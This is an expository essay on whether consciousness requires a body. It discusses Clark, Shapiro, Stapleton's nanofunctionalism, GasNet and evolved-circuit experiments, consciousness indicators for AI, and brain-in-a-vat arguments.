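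The example is awkward for the view that offloading matters in itself. Ada uses her hand, her eyes and a piece of paper to keep track of the 2, while Odder's brain does the same job unaided. If they have the same accounting states, offloading itself isn't the reason Ada has hers.

### Causing an experience and being part of it

The philosopher Ned Block suspects that research on embodiment often confuses the causes of an experience with its constituents. If someone presses on a bruise, the finger causes pain but isn't part of the pain. Similarly, a leg that hits the ground causes a feeling of impact by sending signals to the brain, but this doesn't show that the leg is part of the feeling.

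One way to distinguish precisely between the causes of an experience and its parts is to look for a set of conditions that would guarantee the experience, whatever else was true. Something is part of the experience only if the set needs it. If the right brain activity would guarantee the feeling of impact, however that activity came about, the leg is only a cause of the feeling. Dreams give some support to the view that brain activity is enough, because people can dream of running while their legs lie still. This support is limited because dreams differ from waking perception and the dreamer's brain developed in a body that moved.

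Clark accepts that the distinction is not entirely clear, but thinks it fair to ask which kind of contribution a body makes. He suggests that a contribution is of the strongest kind only if it is impossible to imagine the experience staying the same while the bodily details differ. In a weaker kind, the body happens to be part of the apparatus that carries out a mental process. For example, some steps of Ada's calculation go through her eyes and pencil, so they are more than outside causes of it, but Adder's wriggles and touch-screen could do the same job.

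### Does human vision need a human body?

Lawrence Shapiro argued for a closer connection between mind and body in his 2004 book *The Mind Incarnate*. His target was the idea that a humanlike mind could exist in a very different body. As Clark presents it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To judge depth, people move their heads, which makes near objects shift more than distant ones, and use two eyes a certain distance apart.
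2. These movements and arrangements are part of the process of seeing, not just aids to it.
3. A full description of human vision therefore has to mention the human body.
4. A creature with a different kind of body would therefore have a different visual psychology.

The geometry of two eyes shows what Shapiro has in mind. If the eyes are a distance $b$ apart and both point at an object straight ahead at distance $D$, their lines of sight meet at an angle of about

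$$\theta \approx \frac{b}{D},$$

in radians, so the brain can estimate the distance as $b/\theta$. With eyes 6.5 centimetres apart and an object one metre away, the angle is 0.065 radians, or 3.7 degrees. In a creature with eyes 13 centimetres apart, the angle would be twice as large. A brain that still used the human value of $b$ would therefore place the object only half a metre away. Shapiro is right that the brain's procedure has to suit the body.

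But the creature with widely spaced eyes needs only a different value of $b$ to judge depth the way we do. Clark goes further and imagines Flicker, a creature whose single eye moves rapidly from one side of its face to the other. With suitable neural circuits, Flicker could use the same basic method, much as a fast computer that does one thing at a time can simulate one that does many things at once. If the eye moves 6.5 centimetres between views, the value of $b$ is also the same as ours. Flicker has to remember the first view until it has the second, and the object must not move in between.

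Clark objects that step 4 doesn't follow. The earlier steps show that the body takes part in seeing, but not that only one kind of body could do so. Clark adds that Shapiro's examples may even count against his own wider aim of undermining multiple realisability. If parts of the body can carry out steps of a mental process, there are more ways to build the same mind. It remains possible that Flicker could judge depth exactly as well as we do and yet depth would look different to it.

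### Experience as a possible exception

Clark therefore calls phenomenal experience "the wild card in this whole debate". The body's details may make no difference to accounting but still affect what accounting feels like. In one sense they clearly do, since Ada sees a pencil mark and Adder feels a pattern of dots. It is less clear whether a bodily difference must affect experience even when the brain compensates for it. Sensorimotor theories suggest that it must, because they hold that perceiving consists in using one's practical knowledge of how movements change sensation, and different bodies produce different changes.

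Clark thinks this is unlikely. Later stages of processing might respond to two slightly different signals in the same way, or correct for the difference between them, and in that case he sees no reason to assume the experience would differ. This is plausible for a functionalist, but it doesn't prove the experiences would be the same, and Clark doesn't claim it does.

He is more sympathetic to a close connection between action and the experience of space. He describes creatures who supposedly see the world upside down, but who climb, reach and plan without ever making a mistake or being surprised by the results, and asks whether we can really imagine that the world looks upside down to them. Rick Grush gives a similar example about sound. He argues that hearing a siren as pulsating is partly being able to nod or tap a finger in time with it.

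These arguments rely heavily on what we can imagine, and someone might reply that the creatures have simply learned to act well in a world that looks inverted. Even if the arguments succeed, they connect experience with a readiness to act rather than with flesh. Clark says that a paralysed person could keep this readiness, and he finds no case in which the same experience requires the same kind of body. An agent with a simulated head could presumably be ready to nod in time with a siren.

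### The body as whatever does the body's job

At the end of the paper, Clark proposes that, for the purposes of cognitive science, the body simply is whatever plays a certain role. It is where an agent's decisions first affect the world, and where sensing and acting meet. It lets the agent offload work to its surroundings. It is also a stable platform with properties, such as the distance between two fixed eyes, that the agent can rely on without working them out each time.

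In people, one object does all this and also keeps the brain alive, but different things could do these jobs. Clark refers to a story by Daniel Dennett in which a man's brain sits in a vat and controls his body by radio. He also mentions research on telepresence, in which people operate equipment at a distance. This research suggests that we feel present in a place when we can move sensors there, receive their signals and act on what we sense. Clark therefore accepts that an agent could have a virtual body, a body in scattered parts, or several bodies.

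On this definition, the simulated leg of a hopping machine could be part of a body. McGeer's walker has no body, even though a roboticist would call the whole machine one, because it has no agent whose decisions its legs could carry out.

Someone who thinks living tissue matters may object that Clark has defined a set of controls and called it a body. Clark can reply that he is explaining why bodies matter to cognition, and that describing their role leaves nothing more to explain. This reply is convincing for Ada's accounting but less so for her experience, because his argument concerns what the body contributes to processing information, and he has already allowed that experience may be a special case.

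### A test for embodiment in AI

A functional definition of embodiment also appears in the best-known method for judging whether an AI system might be conscious. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues derived 14 indicators from scientific theories of consciousness. A follow-up, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), presents the method as a way to adjust one's confidence that a system is conscious, not as a pass-or-fail test.

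One of the 14 indicators is embodiment. A system has it if it models how its outputs affect its inputs, including some systematic effects, and uses this model in perception or control. For example, turning one's head left moves the whole visual scene right. An agent that predicts this can tell its own movement from a movement in the world. A program that plays Go may also predict the results of its moves, but it uses the predictions to plan, which doesn't count.

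Butlin, Long and colleagues' definition of embodiment doesn't require a physical body, because their list assumes that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. A system with no body could, by luck, receive exactly the inputs a body would have given it, and so perform the same computations as an embodied system. On this assumption, it must be just as good a candidate for consciousness. They therefore define embodiment by what goes on inside the system, and accept that a system controlling a virtual body can count as embodied.

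They applied the indicator to a virtual rodent that Josh Merel and colleagues built in 2019. Its simulated body had 38 degrees of freedom and was based on the anatomy of laboratory rats. A neural network received signals from the rodent's eyes and body and learned four tasks by trial and error. The network had loops that let it combine new signals with a record of recent ones, so it could plausibly have learned a model of the rodent's body. But nothing in the rodent's surroundings moved by itself, and a few standard movements, such as running, jumping and rearing, were perhaps enough to complete the tasks. The network's success therefore didn't show whether it used such a model.

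PaLM-E, a language model that directed a physical robot, was a weaker candidate in this respect. Its main components had learned by imitating text and movements produced by people, not from the effects of their own outputs. Butlin, Long and colleagues thought AdA was the most likely of their examples to be embodied. AdA controlled only a fairly simple virtual body, but it had learned to make predictions from its past actions and observations. They therefore gave more weight to learning the effects of one's actions than to having a physical robot arm.

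This indicator concerns whether the controller has a model of the body, not how much the body contributes to control. A helpful body can reduce the need for such a model. The controller of a hopping machine with a real spring needs no model of the leg, whereas one that imitates the spring with a motor could use predictions to make up for the motor's delay. But predictions may also be useful for controlling a helpful body, such as a soft arm that bends in complicated ways.

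*Glamour muscles* raises a different doubt about functional accounts of embodiment. It argues that if a body only influences which inputs a machine receives, the machine may learn more efficiently but doesn't use a fundamentally different method. A functionalist can accept this, because on their view the organisation that results from learning matters, regardless of how efficiently the machine learned.

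Chandaria and colleagues have extended the indicator method to theories on which the relevant functions span an organism and its environment. On such a theory, the lucky system without a body would presumably fail, because its inputs only seem to depend on its outputs. A simulated body in a simulated world might still pass, because its inputs do depend on its outputs.

### Robots that hardly use their bodies

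A physical robot may also make very little use of its body. Hoffmann and Patni (2025), in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, reviewed robots controlled by large AI models from 2022 to 2024 and called them only "weakly embodied". Many of these models described every robot arm by the same seven numbers, which gave the gripper's position, orientation and opening but left out the arm's joints. Each number could take only 256 values, so over a range of one metre the gripper would move in steps of about 4 millimetres. The models sent new commands three to ten times a second and did not account for contact forces.

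This made it possible to train one model on data from many different robots, but the model could make almost no use of any robot's particular build. A springy joint could still absorb a shock, but the model couldn't learn to exploit it. The models were also designed for ordinary camera images, so an eye with unevenly spaced cells, like the fly's, would not have helped them. Hoffmann and Patni think the problem is partly inherent, because the more a shared model takes account of the differences between bodies, the less each robot can benefit from what the others have learned.

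They also criticise training robots on recordings of people operating them by remote control, and compare it to an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. Pairs of kittens grew up in the dark except for sessions in which one kitten walked around and its movements carried the other along in a small trolley, so both saw similar things. Afterwards, only the kittens that had walked passed tests such as putting out a paw towards a surface or avoiding an apparent drop. Unlike the kitten in the trolley, a robot that learns from recordings can be given the commands as well as the sensations, but it still can't try an action and see what happens.

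The review predates the current generation of robot models, and Hoffmann and Patni focus on building better robots, not on consciousness. Their diagnosis is still useful to an extended functionalist, because a limb that the rest of the system can't exploit adds little to its organisation. They consider a robot's learning much more embodied when it happens by trial and error in one particular body, even if much of it takes place in simulation. So a learner can make more use of a simulated body than of a real one represented to it only as seven numbers.

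### What offloading can contribute

Extended functionalism also has to explain when a part of the body or its surroundings belongs to the mind. Wheeler's *In Defense of Extended Functionalism* (2010) combines functionalism with the hypothesis that thinking can be spread over brain, body and world. The two fit together well because, if a mental state depends on the role something plays and not on its internal make-up, a thing can't be ruled out of that role just because it is outside the skin. This shows that minds could extend beyond the brain, but not that any particular limb or tool is part of a mind.

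In *Is Cognition Embedded or Extended?*, Wheeler (2013) points out that he once had to remember important phone numbers and now leaves this to his smartphone. This offloading may free his brain for other things, but it doesn't by itself make the phone part of his mind. The alternative he gives is that thinking is *embedded*, so it relies on the body and surroundings for help but takes place in the brain, or at most in the brain and body.

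Wheeler applies this to a study by Susan Goldin-Meadow and colleagues, who asked children to memorise a list, solve mathematical problems and then recall the list. Children who were free to gesture while solving the problems remembered more of the list than children who had to keep their hands still. Goldin-Meadow suggests that gesturing took over some of the mathematical work and left the brain more capacity for the list. Wheeler replies that even if she is right, the gestures may only have helped the children to think, without being part of their thinking.

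Defenders of extended minds often decide such cases using the *parity principle*, according to which we should count a process outside the head as part of someone's thinking if we would count it inside the head. The principle gives different results for the bodies that roboticists discuss. A circuit in a fly's brain that corrected for the direction of an object would count as part of its visual processing, so the spacing of the cells in its eye, which makes the same correction, should count too. No process in a gecko's head could hold it to a wall, so the principle doesn't apply to its feet. The case of a springy leg is less clear, because a nerve circuit that only made a leg behave like a spring might seem more like a reflex than a thought. Wheeler concludes that we first need an account of what makes a process cognitive. He is inclined to think the case for extended minds will eventually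 succeed, but doesn't think the studies of gesture establish it.

Even a successful argument for extended functionalism would mainly concern thought. The most famous example of an extended mind, from Clark and Chalmers (1998), is a notebook that stores a man's beliefs. People have most of their beliefs even when they aren't thinking about them, so a notebook could hold a belief without contributing to any experience. To reach a conclusion about consciousness, an extended functionalist must add that causal roles determine experiences as well as beliefs.

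If they do, a hopping machine's leg matters because the rest of the agent can use its springiness. A steel spring, a simulated spring and a motor that responds in the same way are then equally good, even though the motor saves the controller no work. Offloading can still matter indirectly. A controller that doesn't have to calculate the leg's force may use the spare capacity for something else, as the children who gestured seem to have done, and this could change how the agent is organised. But an engineer could produce the same change by keeping the motor and giving the controller a faster processor.

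## The argument that fine physical detail cannot be abstracted away

Extended functionalists treat a steel spring and a motor as interchangeable if they respond in the same way. This assumes we can describe what a part of the body does for the mind without mentioning most of its physics. In *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment*, the philosopher Mog Stapleton (2016) argues that this assumption is probably false for evolved creatures. She starts with offloading, though she finds the word misleading because it suggests that brains normally do the work and bodies sometimes take over some of it. She concludes that at least some details of our physiology matter fundamentally to cognition and consciousness.

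Stapleton thinks functionalists usually describe the mind too coarsely. Her argument concerns *grain*, the amount of physical detail a functional description includes. On a coarse description, a heart is anything that pumps blood. A finer description might include how quickly it speeds up during exercise, so fewer devices would fit it.

### Stapleton's two theses

*Internal embodiment* is the thesis that the inside of the body, with its organs and hormones, matters fundamentally to cognition and consciousness. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

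1. The brain receives signals about the state of the body, including its temperature, its pains and the condition of its organs. This sense is called interoception.
2. Interoception is plausibly the basis of an animal's sense that things are good or bad for it, and so of its motivation.
3. It also shapes perception from an early stage. In a model by Lisa Feldman Barrett and Moshe Bar, the brain quickly guesses the gist of a scene and fills in the details from past experience, which includes the bodily changes that went with it.
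4. An artificial system that was cognitive in the way we are would need values and motives of its own.
5. It may therefore need an internal body, or something that does the same job.

As Stapleton recognises, the last few words let in a substitute. The state of the gut seems to affect thought through signals in the brain, so a circuit that produced the same signals might do just as well. She therefore adds a thesis of *particular embodiment*, which says that the particular details of how a system is built matter to its cognition:

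1. Evolution tends to produce systems that exploit the physical details of whatever they are made of.
2. Such systems can be simpler and more adaptable than systems that ignore these details.
3. They have no clean division between the algorithm (the procedure they follow) and the implementation (the physical machinery that carries it out).
4. Our own cognition evolved and is adaptable.
5. A functional description of it therefore probably has to include details that people usually dismiss as mere implementation.

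If both theses are right, the internal body contributes to experience in a way that evolution has tied to the details of living tissue, and a simple substitute circuit would leave something out. Stapleton's evidence for particular embodiment comes from two experiments in artificial evolution, in which a program tests many candidate designs, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats this for many generations.

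### Networks with a diffusing gas

Some neurons release nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through the surrounding tissue and can affect cells without any direct connection. *GasNets* are artificial neural networks with a simplified version of this signal. Smith, Husbands and colleagues (2002), in *Neuronal Plasticity and Temporal Adaptivity*, compared them with similar networks without gas, which they called NoGas. In both kinds, the output of a unit is

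$$O = \tanh(Ks + b),$$

where $s$ is the sum of its inputs, $b$ is a constant, and the function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. The gain $K$ determines how strongly the unit responds. In a NoGas network, each unit's gain never changes. In a GasNet, the units have positions on an imaginary plane, and some of them emit gas when they become active. One gas raises the gain of nearby units and another lowers it. At a distance $d$ from its source, the gas can reach a concentration of

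$$e^{-(d/r)^2},$$

where $r$ is the distance at which its influence stops. A unit halfway to that limit therefore receives up to 78 per cent of the full concentration. The gas takes between 1 and 11 time steps to build up, depending on the network's "genes", and the same time to fade.

The networks controlled a simulated robot that had to approach a white triangle and ignore a white square under very variable lighting. GasNets reached perfect scores after significantly fewer evaluations than NoGas networks. To find out why, Smith and colleagues analysed one successful controller of each kind, both of which had evolved the same strategy. A triangle is narrower at the top than a square, so when the robot turns past it, the upper part of its view stays bright for a shorter time, and the controller needs a timer to detect the difference.

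In the GasNet, light made two units emit gas, which accumulated for as long as the light lasted. If enough built up, it raised the gain of another unit, which switched off a motor and made the robot turn past the square. The NoGas controller's timer used three units, all connected to one another, that drifted slowly between two stable states. Evolution could adjust the GasNet's timer by changing one number, the rate at which gas built up, but the NoGas timer had no such simple adjustment.

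Smith and colleagues then changed the speed of the robot's motors, which upset the timing, and let the timers evolve until the controllers were perfect again. They did the same with a random sample of 20 GasNets and 20 NoGas networks that had solved the task, but let the whole network evolve.

| Controllers | Motor speed | Average generations, GasNet | Average generations, NoGas |
|---|---|---|---|
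| Pair with the same strategy | Double | 10 | 409 |
| Pair with the same strategy | Quarter | 30 | 591 |
| Random sample | Double | 107 | 240 |
| Random sample | Quarter | 108 | 116 |

The matched pair evidently overstated the GasNet's advantage. In the random sample the advantage was much smaller, and at quarter speed the averages hardly differed, although the median GasNet run still took significantly fewer generations (13 compared with 21).

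Stapleton argues that the matched controllers do the same job, so explaining why one was so much easier to adapt requires describing the gas as well as the job. This is a fair point about explanation, but the adaptability is a property of a line of descendants, not of any one robot. When the motors ran at double speed, scores in the random sample fell to 0.27 out of 1 for GasNets and 0.26 for NoGas networks. Smith and colleagues found no evidence that GasNets were more robust before they evolved again. Stapleton says that gas also matters to changes within an animal's lifetime, which are more relevant to cognition, but the speed of re-evolution doesn't show this.

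The gas itself may not have been the important detail, either. Smith and colleagues attribute the GasNets' success to processes that run at different speeds, which evolution can easily adjust. They expect other networks to share this property, including some with delays in their connections and no gas. Their explanation therefore relies on a fairly abstract property that several mechanisms could supply.

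The gas in these experiments was virtual, and a computer calculated its concentration at each time step with a simple formula. Later work also used simulation to add more detail. *Flexible couplings* (Philippides, Husbands and colleagues, 2005) introduced two new versions of the GasNet that drew on more features of real gas signalling and evolved better still. *Volume Signalling in Real and Robot Nervous Systems* (Husbands, Philippides and colleagues) used computer models of real nervous systems to show that the shape of the source strongly affects how a gas spreads. GasNets are therefore good evidence that a description of a nervous system can be too coarse, but they can't show that any detail is impossible to simulate.

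### A circuit that relied on its chip

In the other experiment, described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells a user can set to act as different logic gates and connect in different ways. He tested every candidate circuit on the physical chip, so evolution could exploit any physical behavior of the silicon.

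The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson allowed it a corner of 100 cells, set by 1,800 bits, and no clock. Each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, so a signal passing once through all 100 would take about half a microsecond. The tones stay high or low for much longer, 50 or 500 microseconds at a time, and many people thought the task impossible. In each generation, Thompson's equipment played ten half-second tones to each of 50 candidates. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit made no visible errors.

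Thompson froze cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. Only 32 had to remain active, and some of those had no path of connections through which they could affect the output. Freezing one such cell, in a corner, caused only stray pulses or a slight delay, but freezing another severely disrupted the circuit. No other cell used the second cell's output, though two active connections ran through it on their way elsewhere. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

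Thompson writes that the gates "are not being used to 'do' logic". Stapleton concludes that the line between algorithm and implementation has blurred, so nobody can simply transfer this circuit's algorithm to other hardware. Thompson tested something close to this by moving his final population to another part of the same chip. Performance did depend on the original patch of silicon, but the dependence was fairly slight. The circuit that had been best lost about 7 per cent of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of perfection there, and performance was perfect after 100 more generations.

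Stapleton also says that the circuit has much lower computational complexity than a conventional design. Thompson claims that it probably uses much less silicon, which isn't the same thing. A circuit with fewer parts might rely on more complicated physics, and, as with the passive walker, it is hard to say how much of that physics counts as computation.

A diagram of logic gates clearly can't explain this circuit, but an electrical description might. Suppose that two neighbouring wires have voltages $V_1$ and $V_2$, that the first has capacitance $C$ to ground, and that there is a small stray capacitance $C_m$ between them. If a current $I$ flows into the first wire through its intended connections, then

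$$C\frac{dV_1}{dt} = I + C_m\frac{d(V_2-V_1)}{dt}.$$

A logic diagram in effect sets $C_m$ to zero. When $C_m$ is not zero, a change in the second wire's voltage affects the first, even though the wires are not connected. Thompson did not establish that his unconnected cells worked this way, but both of his suggestions involve ordinary electrical effects that engineers can describe with equations.

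Thompson describes the circuit as a system whose voltages vary continuously in continuous time. He says that designing it on paper would require coupled equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon, which isn't practical. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1996), in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, similarly call the use of simulations "problematic". These objections concern practicality and accuracy, and they leave an analogue simulation possible in principle. Thompson didn't build one, so we don't know how detailed it would have to be. But his circuit worked across a range of about 10 degrees Celsius, over which its resistances and delays must have varied, so it can't have depended on their exact values.

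Both experiments also show that other systems can do the same job without the detail in question. NoGas networks found the triangle too, and Thompson says that his task would be trivially easy for a circuit with a clock. So a system can depend on a detail that the task itself doesn't require. Stapleton's conclusion is safest if it concerns systems that are cognitive in the way we are, which is how she usually puts it. It doesn't follow that a mind built differently would need the same details.

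### Nanofunctionalism

Clark had proposed a "Larger Mechanism Story", in which parts of the body and the world can belong to the mechanism of the mind. Stapleton proposes a "Smaller Mechanism Story", or *nanofunctionalism*, a form of functionalism that describes functions at a much finer grain. On this view, a gas that spreads between cells might be part of the algorithm of thought, not just something that helps to carry it out. Stapleton adds that other materials could in principle perform these functions, so her view isn't biased towards biology.

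Nanofunctionalism therefore gives no reason to reject simulated bodies in general. If finer details of a real leg affected cognition, it would count against a simulated leg that consisted only of a spring and a damper, but a more detailed simulation could include those details. Stapleton's view makes an adequate simulated body harder to build, but ruling one out requires the further premise that the details must be physically present and not just calculated.

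The view also needs to limit how much physical detail counts. If a functional description included every molecule, no two people could share a mental state, and one person could hardly have the same state twice. Stapleton leaves open whether nanofunctionalism implies multiple realisability. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* refers to a "consciousness-relevant grain" but does not determine how fine it is. It recommends judging analogue and brain-like chips on their own terms rather than by association with digital computers.

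Thompson varied details such as temperature and position to see whether his system still worked, and similar tests could find the limit for some functions. People think normally while their body temperature drifts by half a degree or so during the day, so a description of thinking can presumably ignore physical differences of that size. Consciousness is harder to test because researchers rely on what people say and do, so they would miss a detail that affected experience but nothing else.

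### From adaptive behaviour to consciousness

Neither experiment concerns consciousness. One produced a robot that finds a triangle and the other a chip that distinguishes two tones, and there is no reason to think either felt anything. Stapleton presents particular embodiment as a thesis about cognition only. The link to consciousness comes from internal embodiment, because interoception seems to affect how the world looks and feels to us.

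To conclude from this that experience depends on the body's fine details, we have to assume that the details that make behaviour adaptable are also the ones that shape experience, and they could easily differ. After a fright, for instance, recovery may depend on how fast a hormone spreads through the blood and breaks down. The feeling of fear might depend on that process in all its detail, or only on the signals that reach the brain. We can't use GasNets and evolved circuits to find out which, because they have no feelings to compare.

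Even within the brain, fine physical detail doesn't separate conscious processes from unconscious ones. The neurons that keep a person breathing in dreamless sleep also have ion channels, chemical signals and a complicated evolutionary history. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025) points out that experience arises from only some levels of the brain's computation, and that nobody knows why.

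### Biological computationalism

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru connect physical detail with consciousness more directly. Their theory, *biological computationalism*, is that consciousness may require the kind of computation that brains perform. In an article for the website Research in Estonia, *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), they give this computation three properties:

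- It is *hybrid*. Discrete events, such as the firing of a neuron, affect continuous processes, such as changing voltages and chemical concentrations, and these affect the events in turn.
- It is *scale-inseparable*. Ion channels, cells, circuits and whole-brain activity influence one another so closely that no single level contains the algorithm.
- It is *metabolically grounded*. The brain has little energy to spare, and this shortage shapes how it is built and how it processes information.

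In *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, a talk by Milinkovic and Aru, Milinkovic gives examples from real neurons. Some neurons don't fire and instead communicate by continuous changes in voltage, which can carry more bits per second than a series of pulses. Neurons also influence one another through the electric fields they jointly produce, even where no synapse connects them. This is rather like the unconnected cells in Thompson's circuit, but the evidence here comes from nervous systems.

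Milinkovic and Aru agree with Stapleton that brains can't be neatly divided into algorithm and implementation, and that other materials could in principle do what brains do. But they demand more of the hardware than Stapleton does. They say that "the algorithm is the substrate", and that digital computers only approximate the continuous processes in brains. Chandaria and colleagues class Milinkovic and Aru's theory as "organismic functionalist".

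Scale-inseparability could be a requirement on the description of the brain or on the machine that runs the simulation. If the description has to include several scales at once, a program could meet the requirement by calculating ion channels, electric fields and brain rhythms together and letting each affect the others. If the machine's own physical levels have to be inseparable, no digital computer qualifies, however detailed its program, because engineers design computers so that a program runs the same way on different chips. Milinkovic intends the stricter requirement, since he says the brain's many scales are part of its structure and not "something that can be simulated". The findings about neurons support only the weaker requirement, because they show which processes a brain simulation should include, not that calculating those processes would remove the experience.

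*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (Dror, Bergerbest and Salti, 2025) describes Buonomano's related view that consciousness unfolds in continuous time, whereas a digital computer works in discrete steps and can be paused without affecting the computation. The difference is real, but a pause leaves no trace in any later state of the program. Even if it interrupted an experience, the simulated mind would go on to think and report the same things.

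Milinkovic also offers evidence about consciousness itself. He and his colleagues measured how closely large-scale brain activity depends on small-scale activity. The dependence was closer in waking people than in people in deep sleep or under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon. Ketamine, another anaesthetic, sometimes left the dependence unchanged or increased it. These results are suggestive, but the dependence was also lower in REM sleep, when people often dream vividly, so it may be related more to being awake than to having experiences. The measure also applies to patterns of activity, so a simulated brain with the same patterns would get the same score, as a simulated leg does on Zahedi and Ay's measure.

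Dror and colleagues object that Milinkovic and Aru appeal to features of experience, such as its unity and continuity, without establishing why their three properties should be part of consciousness and not just features of how animals happen to produce it. Milinkovic says in the talk that the properties are at best necessary and that his list is incomplete. This answers the objection that unconscious processes have the same properties, but not Dror and colleagues' objection that the properties may not be necessary.

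The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) repeats a question from the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau about why physical detail can't be abstracted away for consciousness when it can be for other things the body does, such as motor control. The nerves and muscles that people use to walk are hybrid, work on many scales and have limited energy, yet steel robots with digital controllers walk too. Milinkovic and Aru could reply that walking is defined by its result, whereas experience may depend on how the brain produces it. That reply would be reasonable, but it would make consciousness unlike the skills that roboticists study, so evidence that physical detail helps with those skills would do little to support their claim about consciousness.

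## Theories that require a living body or a particular causal structure

Milinkovic and Aru think the brain's limited energy supply shapes how it computes. That energy comes from the rest of the body, and some theorists conclude that consciousness depends on the whole living organism. One of these theorists' main arguments concerns a brain without a body.

### The brain in a vat

In a well-known thought experiment, surgeons remove someone's brain and keep it alive in a vat, while a supercomputer stimulates its nerves exactly as the body used to. Many philosophers think the person's experiences would stay the same. If so, the body matters to consciousness only through its effects on the brain.

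Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, asked what such a vat would have to do. Diego Cosmelli is a neuroscientist and Evan Thompson a philosopher, and they developed their answer in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (2011). It runs roughly as follows:

1. The brain needs a supply of blood, or something like it, that changes from moment to moment. More has to flow wherever neurons become more active.
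2. The brain generates much of this activity itself, so nobody outside can set the supply in advance. The brain and its life support have to regulate each other.
3. For normal experiences, the brain also needs sensory signals that match its own commands. When it moves the eyes, for example, the signals in the optic nerve have to change accordingly.
4. The best way to provide such signals is to give the brain real sense organs and limbs that it controls.
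5. A system that keeps itself going and controls its own sensing and movement is a body.

A good enough vat would therefore be a substitute body, so the thought experiment doesn't remove the body. The substitute needn't be flesh, but its functional organisation has to be sufficiently like ours. Cosmelli and Thompson use glucose supply to show how much this involves. A normal brain can raise blood glucose by making the adrenal glands release cortisol and adrenaline and by suppressing insulin release from the pancreas. They call their conclusion a null hypothesis, something to assume until there is good reason to reject it.

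One objection is that a brain can need life support that is not part of any experience. The philosopher Jesse Prinz adds that nobody has found cells outside the brain whose activity changes in step with what a person experiences, and that people can feel pain in a limb they have lost. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that this evidence concerns only how one experience differs from another. Volunteers in such research are already awake and aware, and the deeper question is why they are conscious at all. The parts of the brain that seem most important for consciousness itself also regulate the body.

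That reply shows that a brain-only explanation of consciousness may be incomplete, but it doesn't show that the pancreas is part of anyone's experience. Thompson and Cosmelli allow that a brain's state might determine what its owner experiences, even if nobody could ever separate that brain from a body. In that case, any body that kept the brain in the same states would support the same experience.

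### Could the substitute be a simulation?

Thompson and Cosmelli say that the brain's new senses and limbs must be "synthetic, not virtual". Whether they are right depends on which of the vat's two functions we consider.

A real brain needs physical life support. A program can simulate a neuron's metabolism and calculate how much oxygen the neuron needs, but the neuron will die unless a real pump delivers oxygen.

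Sensing and moving are different, because only signals pass between the brain and its limbs. Thompson and Cosmelli cite Daniel Dennett's point that even the fastest computer couldn't calculate the right signals in time, and that storing them in advance would take too much memory because the brain might do so many different things. A physics engine avoids the storage problem by calculating the result of each command as it arrives, but it has to keep up with the brain. Each optic nerve has roughly a million fibres, so updating every fibre a thousand times a second takes about a billion values a second per nerve. Modern computers can handle that much data, though calculating the right values and delivering them to the right fibres would be far harder. These practical difficulties are serious, but they don't show that virtual limbs couldn't work.

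If the brain is simulated too, its neurons need only simulated oxygen, so one program could include the brain, its blood supply, its glands and its limbs. The vat argument suggests that simulating the neurons alone would leave out much of what keeps them working normally. But it gives no reason to reject a simulation of the whole organism, since Thompson and Cosmelli define a body by its functional organisation. To reject such a simulation, they would have to argue that a simulated organism doesn't really keep itself going, or that it has no real world to interact with.

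### Clark's reply

*Spreading the Joy?* (Clark, 2009) responds to the 2010 chapter, which Clark had read in manuscript. Clark thinks a notebook can be part of someone's mind, but he doubts that the machinery of consciousness extends beyond the central nervous system.

He agrees with Cosmelli and Thompson that the vat can't settle whether the body plays a part in experience. If a brain area needed for seeing motion were damaged and a vat supplied what that area used to contribute, the person would see motion again, but this wouldn't show that the area plays no part in normal vision. Similarly, a vat that does everything a body does can't show that bodies play no part in experience.

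Clark then looks for the best version of the argument that brain and body are too entangled to separate. It must also claim that some experiences require a sequence of brain states that only interaction with the body can produce. He compares this to a large orchestra that can't play in quite the same way without its conductor. The philosopher Alva Noë suggests that rolling wine over the tongue may be the only biologically possible way to get the wine's exact taste.

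Even so, the body might only be driving the brain. A transmitter drives the picture on a television from moment to moment, but it isn't part of the television. Clark therefore needs some other way to tell a driver from a part, and he suggests timing. On several theories, consciousness requires distant groups of neurons to fire together with millisecond precision. The body is too slow to join in because it has mass. It acts as a *low-pass filter*, like a wall that lets through the bass of a neighbour's music but not the treble. In the simplest such filter, the fraction of a signal of frequency $f$ that gets through is

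$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(f/f_0)^2}},$$

where $f_0$ depends on the material. If $f_0$ is 5 hertz, 98 per cent of a 1-hertz signal gets through but only 12 per cent of a 40-hertz one. A muscle can then influence the fast processes in the brain but can't take part in them.

Thompson and Cosmelli make three objections to Clark's argument. First, light passes through the eye much faster than the brain responds to it, so the body isn't always the slow part. Second, Clark assumes that perceiving happens inside a person, whereas they think it is a relationship between a person and the world. Third, he discusses experiences that come and go quickly but ignores the background state of being conscious, which changes slowly.

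The first objection doesn't address the muscles, which Clark has in mind. The third is better, because hormones and blood sugar change slowly enough to affect wakefulness despite any filter. But Clark could say that they, too, only drive the brain. In *Minding the Body*, Hanna agrees with Clark that consciousness probably doesn't extend into the world, but thinks that it is essentially embodied and not purely neural.

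Clark's argument doesn't favour physical bodies over simulated ones. He says it applies to people as they were in 2009, and that a fast enough connection between brains and machines could one day enlarge the physical basis of consciousness. A machine with such a connection would be a better candidate for part of that basis than a leg is. If the machine accurately simulated a leg, though, the simulated leg would be as slow as a real one.

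### Bodies that produce themselves

Thompson and Cosmelli's own theory is *enactivism*, which holds that consciousness is a process by which a living organism regulates itself as it interacts with its surroundings. On this view, a body matters because it is alive, whether or not it computes anything.

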